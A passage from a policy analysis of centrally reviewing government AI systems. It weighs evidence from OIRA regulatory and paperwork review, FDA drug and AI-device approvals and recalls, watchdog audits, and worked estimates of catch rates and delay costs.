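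Rare harms are as hard to rule out by testing as by running a pilot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By the paper's method, that regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe system fails once in 100 tries, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. Current testing can easily reach the smaller number but not the larger.

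### Rules before, lawsuits after

Besides advance review, the fear of being sued may restrain a sponsor. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide which works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the damage, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. Lawsuits don't delay a system's release, but like monitoring, they work poorly if victims don't know that a model was involved.

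In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and some wrongdoers never pay in full. In the calculation, q should therefore be the chance that a system is harmful even though its sponsor already faces the threat of a lawsuit. Where that threat works well, fewer harmful systems reach the reviewer, so review is worth less.

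Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a further weakness in making developers pay for harm. A developer that believes its product is safe expects to pay nothing, so liability doesn't slow it down. Taxing the expected harm in advance works only if the regulator knows what the developer believes, and developers would have reason to misreport their beliefs. The best policy in their model is to let systems with little uncertainty go straight to full release and to require a limited trial for the others, after which the regulator approves or withdraws them. If release is irreversible, a trial serves no purpose, and the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

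This is close to the case for reviewing only the riskiest systems, but the model's assumptions favor regulators. Nobody evades the rules, decisions take no time beyond the trial, and the regulator's own beliefs about risk determine what counts as best. The model therefore largely leaves out the formula's terms for diversion, queues and reviewers' mistakes.

### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a careful economic case for adopting new technologies slowly. In its model, a technology can spread through every sector of the economy but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. A sector should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

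One illustration assumes a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average wait of 20 years if it will, and a 50 percent chance that a sector can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities. These timescales are for a technology's spread through a whole economy, not the approval of one system.

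Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that temporarily barring the technology from only the sectors where it could do the most damage can be better than no regulation. This policy requires some knowledge of which sectors those are. They warn of "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that determine the best pace.

Their case for waiting assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 in each, with the second period counted at 90 percent of the first. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If the first period of full use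 shows whether the technology is harmful and adoption is reversible, that threshold rises to about 39 percent. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic planner should slow down to learn, while a pessimistic one may do better to start on a small scale than not at all.

Which assumption fits depends on the system. Laboratory tests can measure how often a model misreads a scanned form, but they can't easily show how caseworkers will behave after relying on it for a year. A reviewer learns little about that kind of question by making the sponsor wait, and would learn more from a small, reversible trial. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study the harder case, in which information arrives only after an activity has begun and undoing it is costly.

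### What has to be measured

With these invented numbers, reviewing all 100 systems prevents as much harm as it causes if the catch rate rises from 40 to 47 percent, or if the delay falls from four months to about 3.3. A study that placed the catch rate between 30 and 60 percent would therefore be too imprecise to show whether such a rule was worthwhile.

Whether central review reduces total harm depends on the catch rate, the delay, and two unknowns, reviewer bias and diversion. Bias enters the formula in two places because reviewers let through more harmful systems from sponsors they favor and refuse more good systems from sponsors they are hostile to. To estimate the effect of diversion, we need to know how many sponsors avoid review, whether the systems that escape are the dangerous ones, and how much more harm those systems do outside review than they would have done without the rule.

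## Whether central review improves decisions

In the worked calculation, raising the catch rate from 40 to 47 percent turned a loss into a break-even. The main studies of OIRA do not measure the catch rate. Researchers have counted how often drafts changed during review and scored the economic analysis that agencies published with their rules. Neither method shows whether the changes prevented any harm. Neither counts the harmful drafts that OIRA missed, so nobody can work out what share it caught.

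### Eighty-five draft rules

The most detailed count is *Rulemaking* (2003), by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress. OIRA finished 642 reviews between July 2001 and June 2002. GAO read the files on 85 of them, from nine health, safety and environmental offices, to find out what OIRA had done in each. It chose only rules that OIRA's database listed as changed, withdrawn or returned.

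| What happened in review | Rules |
|---|---|
| OIRA suggested significant changes | 17 |
| OIRA returned the rule over its substance | 7 |
| OIRA asked the agency to withdraw the rule | 1 |
| OIRA mainly suggested changes to the explanatory text, or asked the agency to invite comment on a point | 34 |
| OIRA suggested minor editing or nothing | 20 |
| OIRA returned the rule for a procedural fault | 2 |
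| The agency withdrew the rule itself, or agreed with OIRA to do so | 4 |

OIRA had a significant effect on 25 of the 85 rules, or 29 percent. GAO counted a change as significant if it altered a rule's scope, impact, or estimated costs or benefits. OIRA most often edited the preamble, the text that explains a rule. Those edits made rules easier to understand and could influence the final version.

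The 29 percent figure overstates OIRA's effect on all rules, because GAO left out every rule that passed unchanged. If the same share held for all 393 rules that OIRA's database listed as changed, withdrawn or returned that year, OIRA would have significantly affected about 116 of 642 rules, or 18 percent. This estimate is rough because the nine offices may not be typical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone wrote 14 of the 17 rules that OIRA significantly changed.

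GAO also missed some of OIRA's influence. OIRA often reads drafts informally before agencies submit them, and it has said its influence can be greatest then. Nobody has to record changes made at that stage, and the formal review that follows can last a single day. Even for formal reviews, agencies clearly identified the changes OIRA suggested in only about 62 percent of the rules that required them to do so. Some agencies told researchers that they don't propose provisions they expect OIRA to dislike, according to the Congressional Research Service. When GAO looked at 12 more rules in 2009, it found that 10 had changed during review, about half of them in the text of the regulation.

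Whether OIRA's changes improved the rules depends on the test used. In 22 of the 25 significantly affected rules, OIRA's suggestions altered the costs or benefits, or the agency's estimates of them. In one of these, an EPA rule on the water that power stations draw in for cooling, OIRA wanted to let plants choose measures suited to their own site. EPA expected this to bring somewhat lower benefits at a much lower cost, which is a clear gain on a cost-benefit test. Driesen asked instead whether the rules still protected as much, and judged that OIRA had weakened 24 of the same 25. Anyone measuring a catch rate has to choose between these tests first, and supporters and critics of OIRA choose differently.

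The number of refusals is no better a measure. OIRA returned 21 rules in John Graham's first eight months as administrator, then only two of more than 850 over the next 15 months. OIRA officials said agencies had started submitting better work. That may be right, but returns would also have fallen if OIRA had become less demanding.

### Longer reviews and better analysis

Other researchers have asked whether review improves the regulatory impact analysis, the agency's assessment of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University scored these analyses from 0 to 5 on each of eight criteria, for a maximum of 40. The center is not a neutral party, since it made 44 of the 71 nominations when OIRA asked the public in 2001 to nominate rules to change or scrap. But its criteria follow the government's guidance.

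*Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig and Fike, 2016) uses scores for the quality of analysis behind 71 proposed rules that OIRA cleared between 2008 and 2010. The average score was 24 points, and the highest was 33. Rules that spent longer at OIRA had better analysis, although each extra day added less. By the paper's simplest estimate, a rule that spent 60 days in review scored a little over one point more than a similar rule that spent 30. Scores were nearly three points lower when a career official ran OIRA before the Senate confirmed a new head, perhaps because the office then had less political influence.

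The agencies' own preparation seems to have mattered more than an extra month of review. Rules scored about four points higher if they followed an earlier public notice or request for information, but about four points lower if they followed a public meeting. Ellig and Fike suggest that agencies may have written less down after discussing the issues in person. If so, the scores partly measure how much an agency documents, not only how well it reasons.

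*Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) compared types of rule from 2008. Rules that carry out federal spending or revenue programs got reviews about 48 percent shorter than rules that require or forbid something, and their analysis scored about 47 percent lower. McLaughlin and Ellig think agencies do less work when they know OIRA will mainly check the budget figures. But agencies might analyze spending and revenue rules less thoroughly under any reviewer. The rules the Bush administration rushed out in its last months also scored badly, although OIRA had not reviewed them any faster, so something besides review time must explain their low scores.

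All of these scores are for the versions that agencies published after review. Without scores for the drafts they submitted, it's impossible to tell whether OIRA improved the analysis or just spent longer on rules that agencies had already studied closely. This would be fairly easy to test if agencies released the drafts.

Better analysis may also not lead to better decisions. Interviews with agency economists, cited by Ellig and Fike, suggest that agencies frequently decide first and then ask for an analysis to justify the choice. Studies of the rules themselves are less encouraging than studies of the paperwork. Farrow's *Improving Regulatory Performance* tested whether White House review had changed outcomes, using the fate of regulations and their estimated economic effects. Ellig and Fike list it among the research that found little systematic effect on cost-effectiveness. The Congressional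 Research Service describes a study of reviews from before Clinton's 1993 order, which found that OIRA had blocked some inefficient rules but had not lowered the cost per life saved for many of the others. Cost per life saved is a much more direct measure of harm than a score out of 40, but agencies forecast it before a rule takes effect, and few check the forecasts afterward.

How much central review catches may also depend on who is submitting. Ellig (2012), in *Trickle-down Regulatory Impact Analysis*, suspected that agencies could get by with weaker analysis when their mission matched the administration's priorities, as with homeland security under Bush and health care under Obama. If so, a White House office reviewing AI might be most lenient with the systems the President most wanted.

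### What paperwork review has caught

The evidence on forms and surveys is less systematic, but it includes more cases in which review clearly helped someone. Public comment contributed little to these benefits. In a random sample of forms that OMB had approved as of May 2004, GAO estimated that 7 percent of the first notices drew any comment. Shapiro found in 2012 that 8.7 percent of active forms had received comments during their last review, and officials told him that useful comments were concentrated on a few forms. GAO suggested that Congress consider dropping the first notice, but Congress has not acted.

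Review inside the agencies doesn't catch much either. Before a form goes to OIRA, the agency's Chief Information Officer must certify that it meets ten legal standards, such as avoiding duplication and using plain language. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2005) followed 12 forms through this process at four agencies. The officers certified them although the supporting evidence was often partial or missing. In nine cases the agency offered no evidence that the office collecting the information had a plan and the resources to use it. The officers' reviews did not reduce the burden of any of the 12 forms, and OMB approved them all. OMB objected that GAO had not shown any of these forms to be useless or too burdensome, and GAO agreed that it had not examined this.

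Better evidence of what ordinary review misses comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each year it picks a few tax forms that have already passed its own review and OMB's, and studies them in depth with the people who fill them in and the staff who use the answers. It reported that these studies had saved the public more than 200 million hours since 2002. For comparison, Americans spent about 8.1 billion hours on all federal paperwork in 2003. The savings are the agency's own estimate, but even half that amount would mean two rounds of approval had left a lot of waste in place.

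Shapiro's estimate that OIRA improves a few hundred forms a year is hard to turn into a catch rate, because that also depends on how many forms were faulty. Suppose OIRA reviews 3,000 forms and improves 300. If 400 of the 3,000 had serious faults, it caught 75 percent of them, but if 1,500 did, it caught 20 percent. The estimate measures how often OIRA's work is useful, which matters for its workload. The IRS experience suggests that the number of faulty forms isn't small.

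The successes are still worth having. OMB (2013) estimated the saving from ending truck drivers' needless inspection reports at $1.7 billion a year. OMB attributes the change to the Department of Transportation, while Mechanick credits OIRA with spotting the problem, so the department and OIRA probably share the credit.

People who receive disability benefits must periodically show that they still qualify. Kyle Gardiner, an OIRA desk officer, worked with the Social Security Administration to put that process online and fill in people's earlier answers, so that they no longer had to start from a blank form. He was one of 24 finalists in 2024 for a national award for civil servants. In another review, OIRA approved a form about repaying overpaid benefits on condition that the agency also work on why it was overpaying people. The Niskanen Center credits that work with a fall in overpayments,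 making this one of the few cases with a result beyond the paperwork.

OIRA also noticed that Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard were asking commercial ships for much the same information on arrival and departure, and got Customs to start removing the duplication. It did something similar with the forms for bringing a dog into the country, which involved Customs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

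Former OIRA officials chose many of these examples, and they naturally picked good ones. Almost all the examples saved time or money, and none shows OIRA stopping something dangerous. They do show that a central office is good at noticing problems that involve several agencies. Gardiner and his colleagues didn't need to be experts in shipping or trucks. They could see forms from several agencies, and they had enough authority to make two agencies agree on a change that meant more work for one of them.

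### What a reviewer of AI has to know

A reviewer who read the file on an AI system could catch similar problems. With the disability benefits tool, a careful generalist could notice that another agency bought and abandoned the same product, that the application doesn't compare the model's errors with the staff's, or that claimants have no way to appeal. These faults are serious and take little technical skill to find. But if the model misreads handwritten medical notes, the reviewer will find out only if the agency has tested for that and reported the results honestly.

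OIRA faced a milder version of this problem. Critics in the 1980s complained that its staff lacked the technical knowledge to tell agencies what to put in their rules. Between 2001 and 2003, OIRA hired five specialists in fields such as epidemiology, engineering and health economics to question agencies' science more closely. Five people could make a difference because much of the argument over a regulation concerns evidence that a specialist can read and criticize at a desk. But the most important evidence about an AI system may not exist until somebody produces it.

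The reviewer needs test cases with known answers, taken from the agency's own files. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, a random test of 400 files will usually estimate its error rate to within about three percentage points. That's precise enough to judge the system overall, but not to judge how it treats a small group. If people with a rare condition make up 5 percent of claimants, the test will include about 20 of them. A model that is wrong about 10 percent of these people has a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 right. It could also easily make two or three mistakes, as could a model that is wrong about 20 percent of them. To judge how a model treats that group, the reviewer needs several hundred of the group's files.

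Finding the right answers is even harder. The easiest source to use is the agency's past decisions, but those contain mistakes, as the error rates for food benefits show. A model tested against them would score better for repeating the staff's mistakes, so someone who knows the benefit rules has to review the files again. The agency may have few people available to do that.

The reviewer also needs to be able to run the system. Querying a vendor's model is enough to measure its errors, but not to learn what data the vendor trained it on or whether the vendor plans to replace it.

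Caseworkers may treat a score as advice during testing but as the decision once each of them has 90 files to clear in a week. The program's own staff are most likely to know this, but they may also want the system approved. A central office is more likely to know how to test a model and what went wrong in other agencies. Good review probably needs both kinds of knowledge, which is a reason to send central testers into the agency to work with people who know the program but have no stake in the purchase.

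Langevin thinks agencies need procurement specialists, privacy and civil liberties experts, and people who know the subject, as well as people who can evaluate models. The General Services Administration has set up an AI safety team to review potentially high-impact uses, but other agencies don't have to do the same. The Biden administration's memo assigned independent evaluation to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, while the current memo lets any uninvolved colleague do it.

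### Who does this work now

Chief AI Officers approve the waivers and pilots that let agencies skip safeguards, so their expertise matters. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked up who held the job at 266 federal agencies as of October 2024. They found that agencies had publicly named 80 officers, including those at all 24 of the largest agencies.

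Of the 80 officers, 71 had another job. Many were also their agency's Chief Information Officer or Chief Data Officer. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Forty-five had identifiable experience in technology outside government, but fewer had worked specifically on AI, and three had doctorates in computer science. One officer told the researchers that there was too little knowledge of AI on the council where the officers meet.

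Agencies have sensible reasons for giving the job to someone who already has one. Officers told Wang and colleagues that insiders know their agency's systems and can get things done quickly, and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. They saw more need for a dedicated person at larger agencies, where AI work and questions from Congress and the press can overload someone with two roles. About a third of agencies asked for AI money in their 2025 budgets. Outside the Defense Department, the average request for the officer's staff and operations was $270,000, which might pay for one or two experienced engineers.

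These figures measure qualifications, not how many problems reviewers catch. A Chief Information Officer with a good team could review AI systems very well without ever having trained a model. The figures also predate the staff losses of 2025. Still, they make it hard to assume that agencies have the skills to test what they buy, and a new central office would have to recruit from the same small pool of candidates.

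### What watchdogs have found

Audits provide some of the best evidence of what approval processes miss, because they examine systems that have already gone through the process or bypassed it. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports on an audit of the Small Business Administration by its inspector general. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI and had not convened its AI governance board. Its public inventory omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans.

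Managers told the auditors that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model would flag loans as possibly fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract for the work in January 2026 and said in July that it was expanding that work. The audit appeared in September, and the agency then agreed to all six recommendations, including a better process for classifying AI.

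The auditors caught a classification error, which an informed outsider can do by comparing a contract with a definition. They did not establish whether the model wrongly flags honest borrowers. The audit also covered only one agency, which was already struggling with the rules and had published its first AI inventory two months late.

The Ontario audit of the facial recognition system examined the technical evidence in more depth. The vendor had tested the system and the ministry had the results, so the failure was that nobody competent insisted that the vendor fill the gaps in the evidence. A central reviewer with the right staff could plausibly have caught the problem before launch.

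Canada's published peer reviews should make it possible to study the faults that reviewers catch more systematically. A researcher could list the faults each review found, check which ones the department fixed, and compare them with the problems that came to light after launch. The results would need careful interpretation because departments choose their own reviewers.

Governments could also directly measure what share of faults a reviewer of AI systems catches. They have never been able to do this for OIRA, because nobody can submit a fake regulation with a known flaw for White House review and see what happens to the economy. With an AI system, though, an auditor could take a working model, plant a fault in it, such as a high error rate for one group of claimants, and submit it for approval alongside the real ones. After 100 such submissions, the auditor would know the catch rate for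 that kind of fault to within about ten percentage points. Getting within five points, the precision needed to tell a 40 percent catch rate from 47 percent, would take around 400 submissions.

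## What medical approval shows about speed and harm

Planted faults would measure what a reviewer notices, but not how many people an approved system later hurts. OIRA and PRA records contain almost nothing on injuries. Medical regulators do collect injury data, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI products as well as drugs.

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The agency has traditionally wanted at least two adequate, well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes. Most devices that need FDA authorization have an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, and it usually needs no new clinical trial. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.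 A low- or moderate-risk device with no existing equivalent goes through the De Novo route. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, calls 510(k) the easiest of these routes.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

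Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that the FDA's drug approvals clustered in the weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

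FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers defended their conclusion. Either way, the withdrawal figure is uncertain because safety withdrawals are rare. Its confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying two or three drugs could change the figure a great deal.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides a partly independent check. It followed the 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. There were 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals, and they affected 71 of the products (32 percent). Products approved near their deadlines had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other products (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

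However, products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of those that took longer, so a short review isn't dangerous in itself. One explanation is that the FDA approves a drug quickly when the evidence is clear and uses all its time when it has doubts. In that case, the near-deadline drugs would have been riskier under any schedule. The other is that a deadline pushes reviewers to settle their doubts too soon. The two studies can't fully separate these explanations, and both may be right.

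A slower review would also have missed many of the problems. Most of the trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. A trial of that size, like a small pilot of an AI tool, can easily miss a rare harm, however long the FDA studies the results. In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years.

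A safety event also shows that someone was monitoring the drug. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs* that the warnings meant the FDA was doing a good job of following drugs after approval.

The FDA also grants accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. In Downing's sample, these drugs had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 (69 percent) later had a safety action. Most of these actions were new warnings on the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study has no comparison group and counts milder actions than Downing did, so its 69 percent can't be compared with his 32 percent.

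### How faster review can raise both harm and benefit

Suppose a faster office approves 20 good drugs one year sooner, and each saves 500 life-years in that extra year, for a total gain of 10,000. The office also approves one harmful drug that a slower review would have stopped, and patients lose 2,000 life-years in each of the four years before anybody notices, or 8,000 in all. Faster review has caused more harm, but patients are still 2,000 life-years better off. If twice as many people had taken the harmful drug, patients would have been 6,000 life-years worse off.

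*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used sales, review times and withdrawals to weigh the value of earlier access under the user-fee law against the harm from unsafe drugs. It estimated the combined gain to companies and patients at $14–31 billion, which it converted into 140,000–310,000 life-years. It estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. The paper called this an extreme upper bound because the estimate attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most.

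The estimate of harm was much less reliable than it looked because it came from an FDA database of reports by patients, doctors and companies who suspected that a drug had hurt someone. Most people never file a report, and the FDA warns against using the database to work out how common a side effect is. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, the reports added up to 1,349 deaths from heart attacks.

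David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used patient records from a large Californian health plan instead. They estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, 44 percent of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each victim lost 16.2 years of life. On that assumption, Vioxx alone would have caused the loss of about 627,000 life-years, which is 11 times their upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs and twice their highest estimate of the gains.

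Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of Vioxx deaths as the product of a mathematical model. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. If it wouldn't have, those deaths shouldn't be counted against faster review. So the user-fee law may well have done more good than harm, but the answer depends on who is right about one drug, which is a good reason to distrust any average stated with confidence. In the worked calculation for AI systems, changing the harm per bad system could also reverse the result.

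Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that a cost-benefit analysis of the FDA is incomplete unless it also counts the possibly unsafe treatments outside the agency's jurisdiction that people use before an approved one arrives. He also finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which extended well beyond health to the wider economy. The pandemic was an extreme case, because few products are worth as much per month as a vaccine was then.

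### AI devices and the evidence behind them

By September 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries. By Mesko's count, the agency authorized six of them in 2015 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology. IntuitionLabs, a software company, notes that the list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI terms.

Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. So 96 percent reached the market because they resembled an existing device. That device may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older one, so even if each clearance is reasonable, the chain can rest on a product that nobody tested on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, attributes much of the gap in evidence to this.

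Lunde searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions to hospital.

This may be less bad than it sounds. A device that measures the size of a tumor on a scan can be accurate and useful even if no trial has shown that its users' patients live longer. Many devices also have some weaker evidence. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at 903 devices authorized by August 2024 and found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of them (56 percent). They also checked which devices had been recalled.

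| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Outsiders may have little to check even when a device has a reported study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers the same 43 recalled devices. Thirteen had a clinical study, and only four of those had details of the study's design.

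### Early recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events.

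Of the 182 events, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Since clearance rarely involves a trial, the first year of sales may be the first real test for many of these products. Companies were also slow to complete recalls. When the study ended, 108 were still open, and 20 of those were more than three years old.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after allowing for the type of company, the year and the specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies, which accounted for 53 percent of the devices and 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be the cause. Large companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units to more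 hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. In their sample, manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of products with AI built into a piece of equipment but only 2.1 percent of devices that were software alone, so some of the recalls probably had little to do with the AI. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that a typical piece of radiology equipment with built-in AI and no reported safety problems had a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9 percent chance if it didn't. The ranges of uncertainty around those two figures overlap heavily. Untested devices probably do fail more often, but how much more often is unknown.

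The most useful finding for government may be about how people use the devices. Users, manufacturers and foreign regulators reported that 31 devices were used in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. Manufacturers recalled 12 of these devices, and no other reported problem involved as many recalled devices. A test on stored scans can't reveal this problem, since nobody is using the device.

### Changes approved in advance

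AI devices raise the same problem as AI in government offices, because the maker will want to change the software after approval. The FDA now lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Any other change follows the normal rules. The agency issued final guidance in August 2025, which IntuitionLabs describes as a shift toward managing a device over its whole life.

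For a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays, the plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanner models, provided it still finds at least 95 percent of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover offering the program for children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

A change plan like this moves the reviewer's work earlier and suits software better than an approval that lasts a set number of years, but it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The fixed set of test images also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a company that tests twenty versions on the same images can end up choosing the one that happens to suit them. Both recall studies end in 2024, too early to show whether devices with change plans do better or worse.

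### Clinical software that the FDA doesn't review

Congress took some medical software out of the FDA's hands in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A program isn't a medical device under that law if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies;
- it supports or advises a health professional;
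- it lets that professional check the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that its 2022 guidance set limits Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That guidance treated a program as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options, because a single answer leaves less room for the doctor's own judgment. Under the new guidance, the FDA will generally not enforce its rules against such a program if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define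 "clinically appropriate."

The guidance also stopped treating time pressure alone as enough to make software a device, according to the National Law Review. A day later, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports.

All this depends on the doctor actually checking. A doctor with ten minutes can follow a program's reasoning, but in an emergency the same doctor may simply follow its recommendation. The Cures Act exempts software if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The federal rules for agencies' own high-impact AI are stricter on this point, because they apply even when a human makes the final decision.

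The FDA has no settled approach to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. None of the 1,614 devices on the agency's list uses generative AI, although hospital staff can open a chatbot without asking anyone. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how to assess devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). By November the agency had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

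In a pilot, the FDA is letting four companies, Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind, offer tools to patients without the usual marketing authorization if they send it data on how the tools perform, according to Yesil Science's summary, *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Critics object that the companies largely define their own safety limits. The pilot could produce the evidence that the 510(k) process usually doesn't, but only if the FDA can tell from the companies' data when a tool has hurt someone.

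### What carries over to government

A government reviewer of AI could copy the change plan almost as it stands. The benefits agency from the earlier example could agree with the reviewer in advance which model updates it may install and which tests each must pass first. The reviewer could also learn from the weakness of 510(k). If it approves a tool because the tool resembles one that another agency uses, somebody should check whether the first tool was tested, and on what. If the reviewer works to a deadline, auditors should look hardest at approvals made in the last few weeks before it.

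The drug studies apply less well to AI because the FDA has resources that no AI office has. It receives results from controlled trials that companies pay for, and industry fees help fund its large staff of doctors, statisticians and chemists who review them. OIRA has fewer than 60 posts and collects no fees. The FDA approved Vioxx even with these resources, so an AI office that reads only the sponsor's own assessment would probably miss more.

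A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, so we can learn a lot about how it will work in other hospitals from a good trial in one. But an AI model's accuracy can vary from office to office, so one large trial before launch would be less useful than it is for a drug, and a small test in each office would be more useful.

Government use of AI has no equivalent of the FDA's injury reports. Device makers must report problems to the FDA, and doctors can choose to, but nobody has a duty to tell a central office that a model wrongly cut off someone's benefits.

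In one way, though, benefit programs measure harm better than voluntary reports of drug injuries do. Voluntary reports can't give a rate because nobody knows how many injuries go unreported, so the estimates for Vioxx differed by a factor of almost 30. The error rates for food benefits avoid this problem because they come from samples of past decisions. If agencies also recorded which decisions a model had influenced, the same samples would show how often people wrongly lost benefits with and without the model.

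## How long review takes and what waiting costs

OIRA records when it receives each draft rule and when it finishes its review, so we know far more about its delays than about its effect on safety. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) tabulates the figures back to 1991. Crews works for a think tank that favors less regulation, but the numbers come from OIRA's own database. The table gives a selection.

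| Year | Reviews completed | Average length (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 1994 | 831 | 31 |
| 2000 | 582 | 62 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
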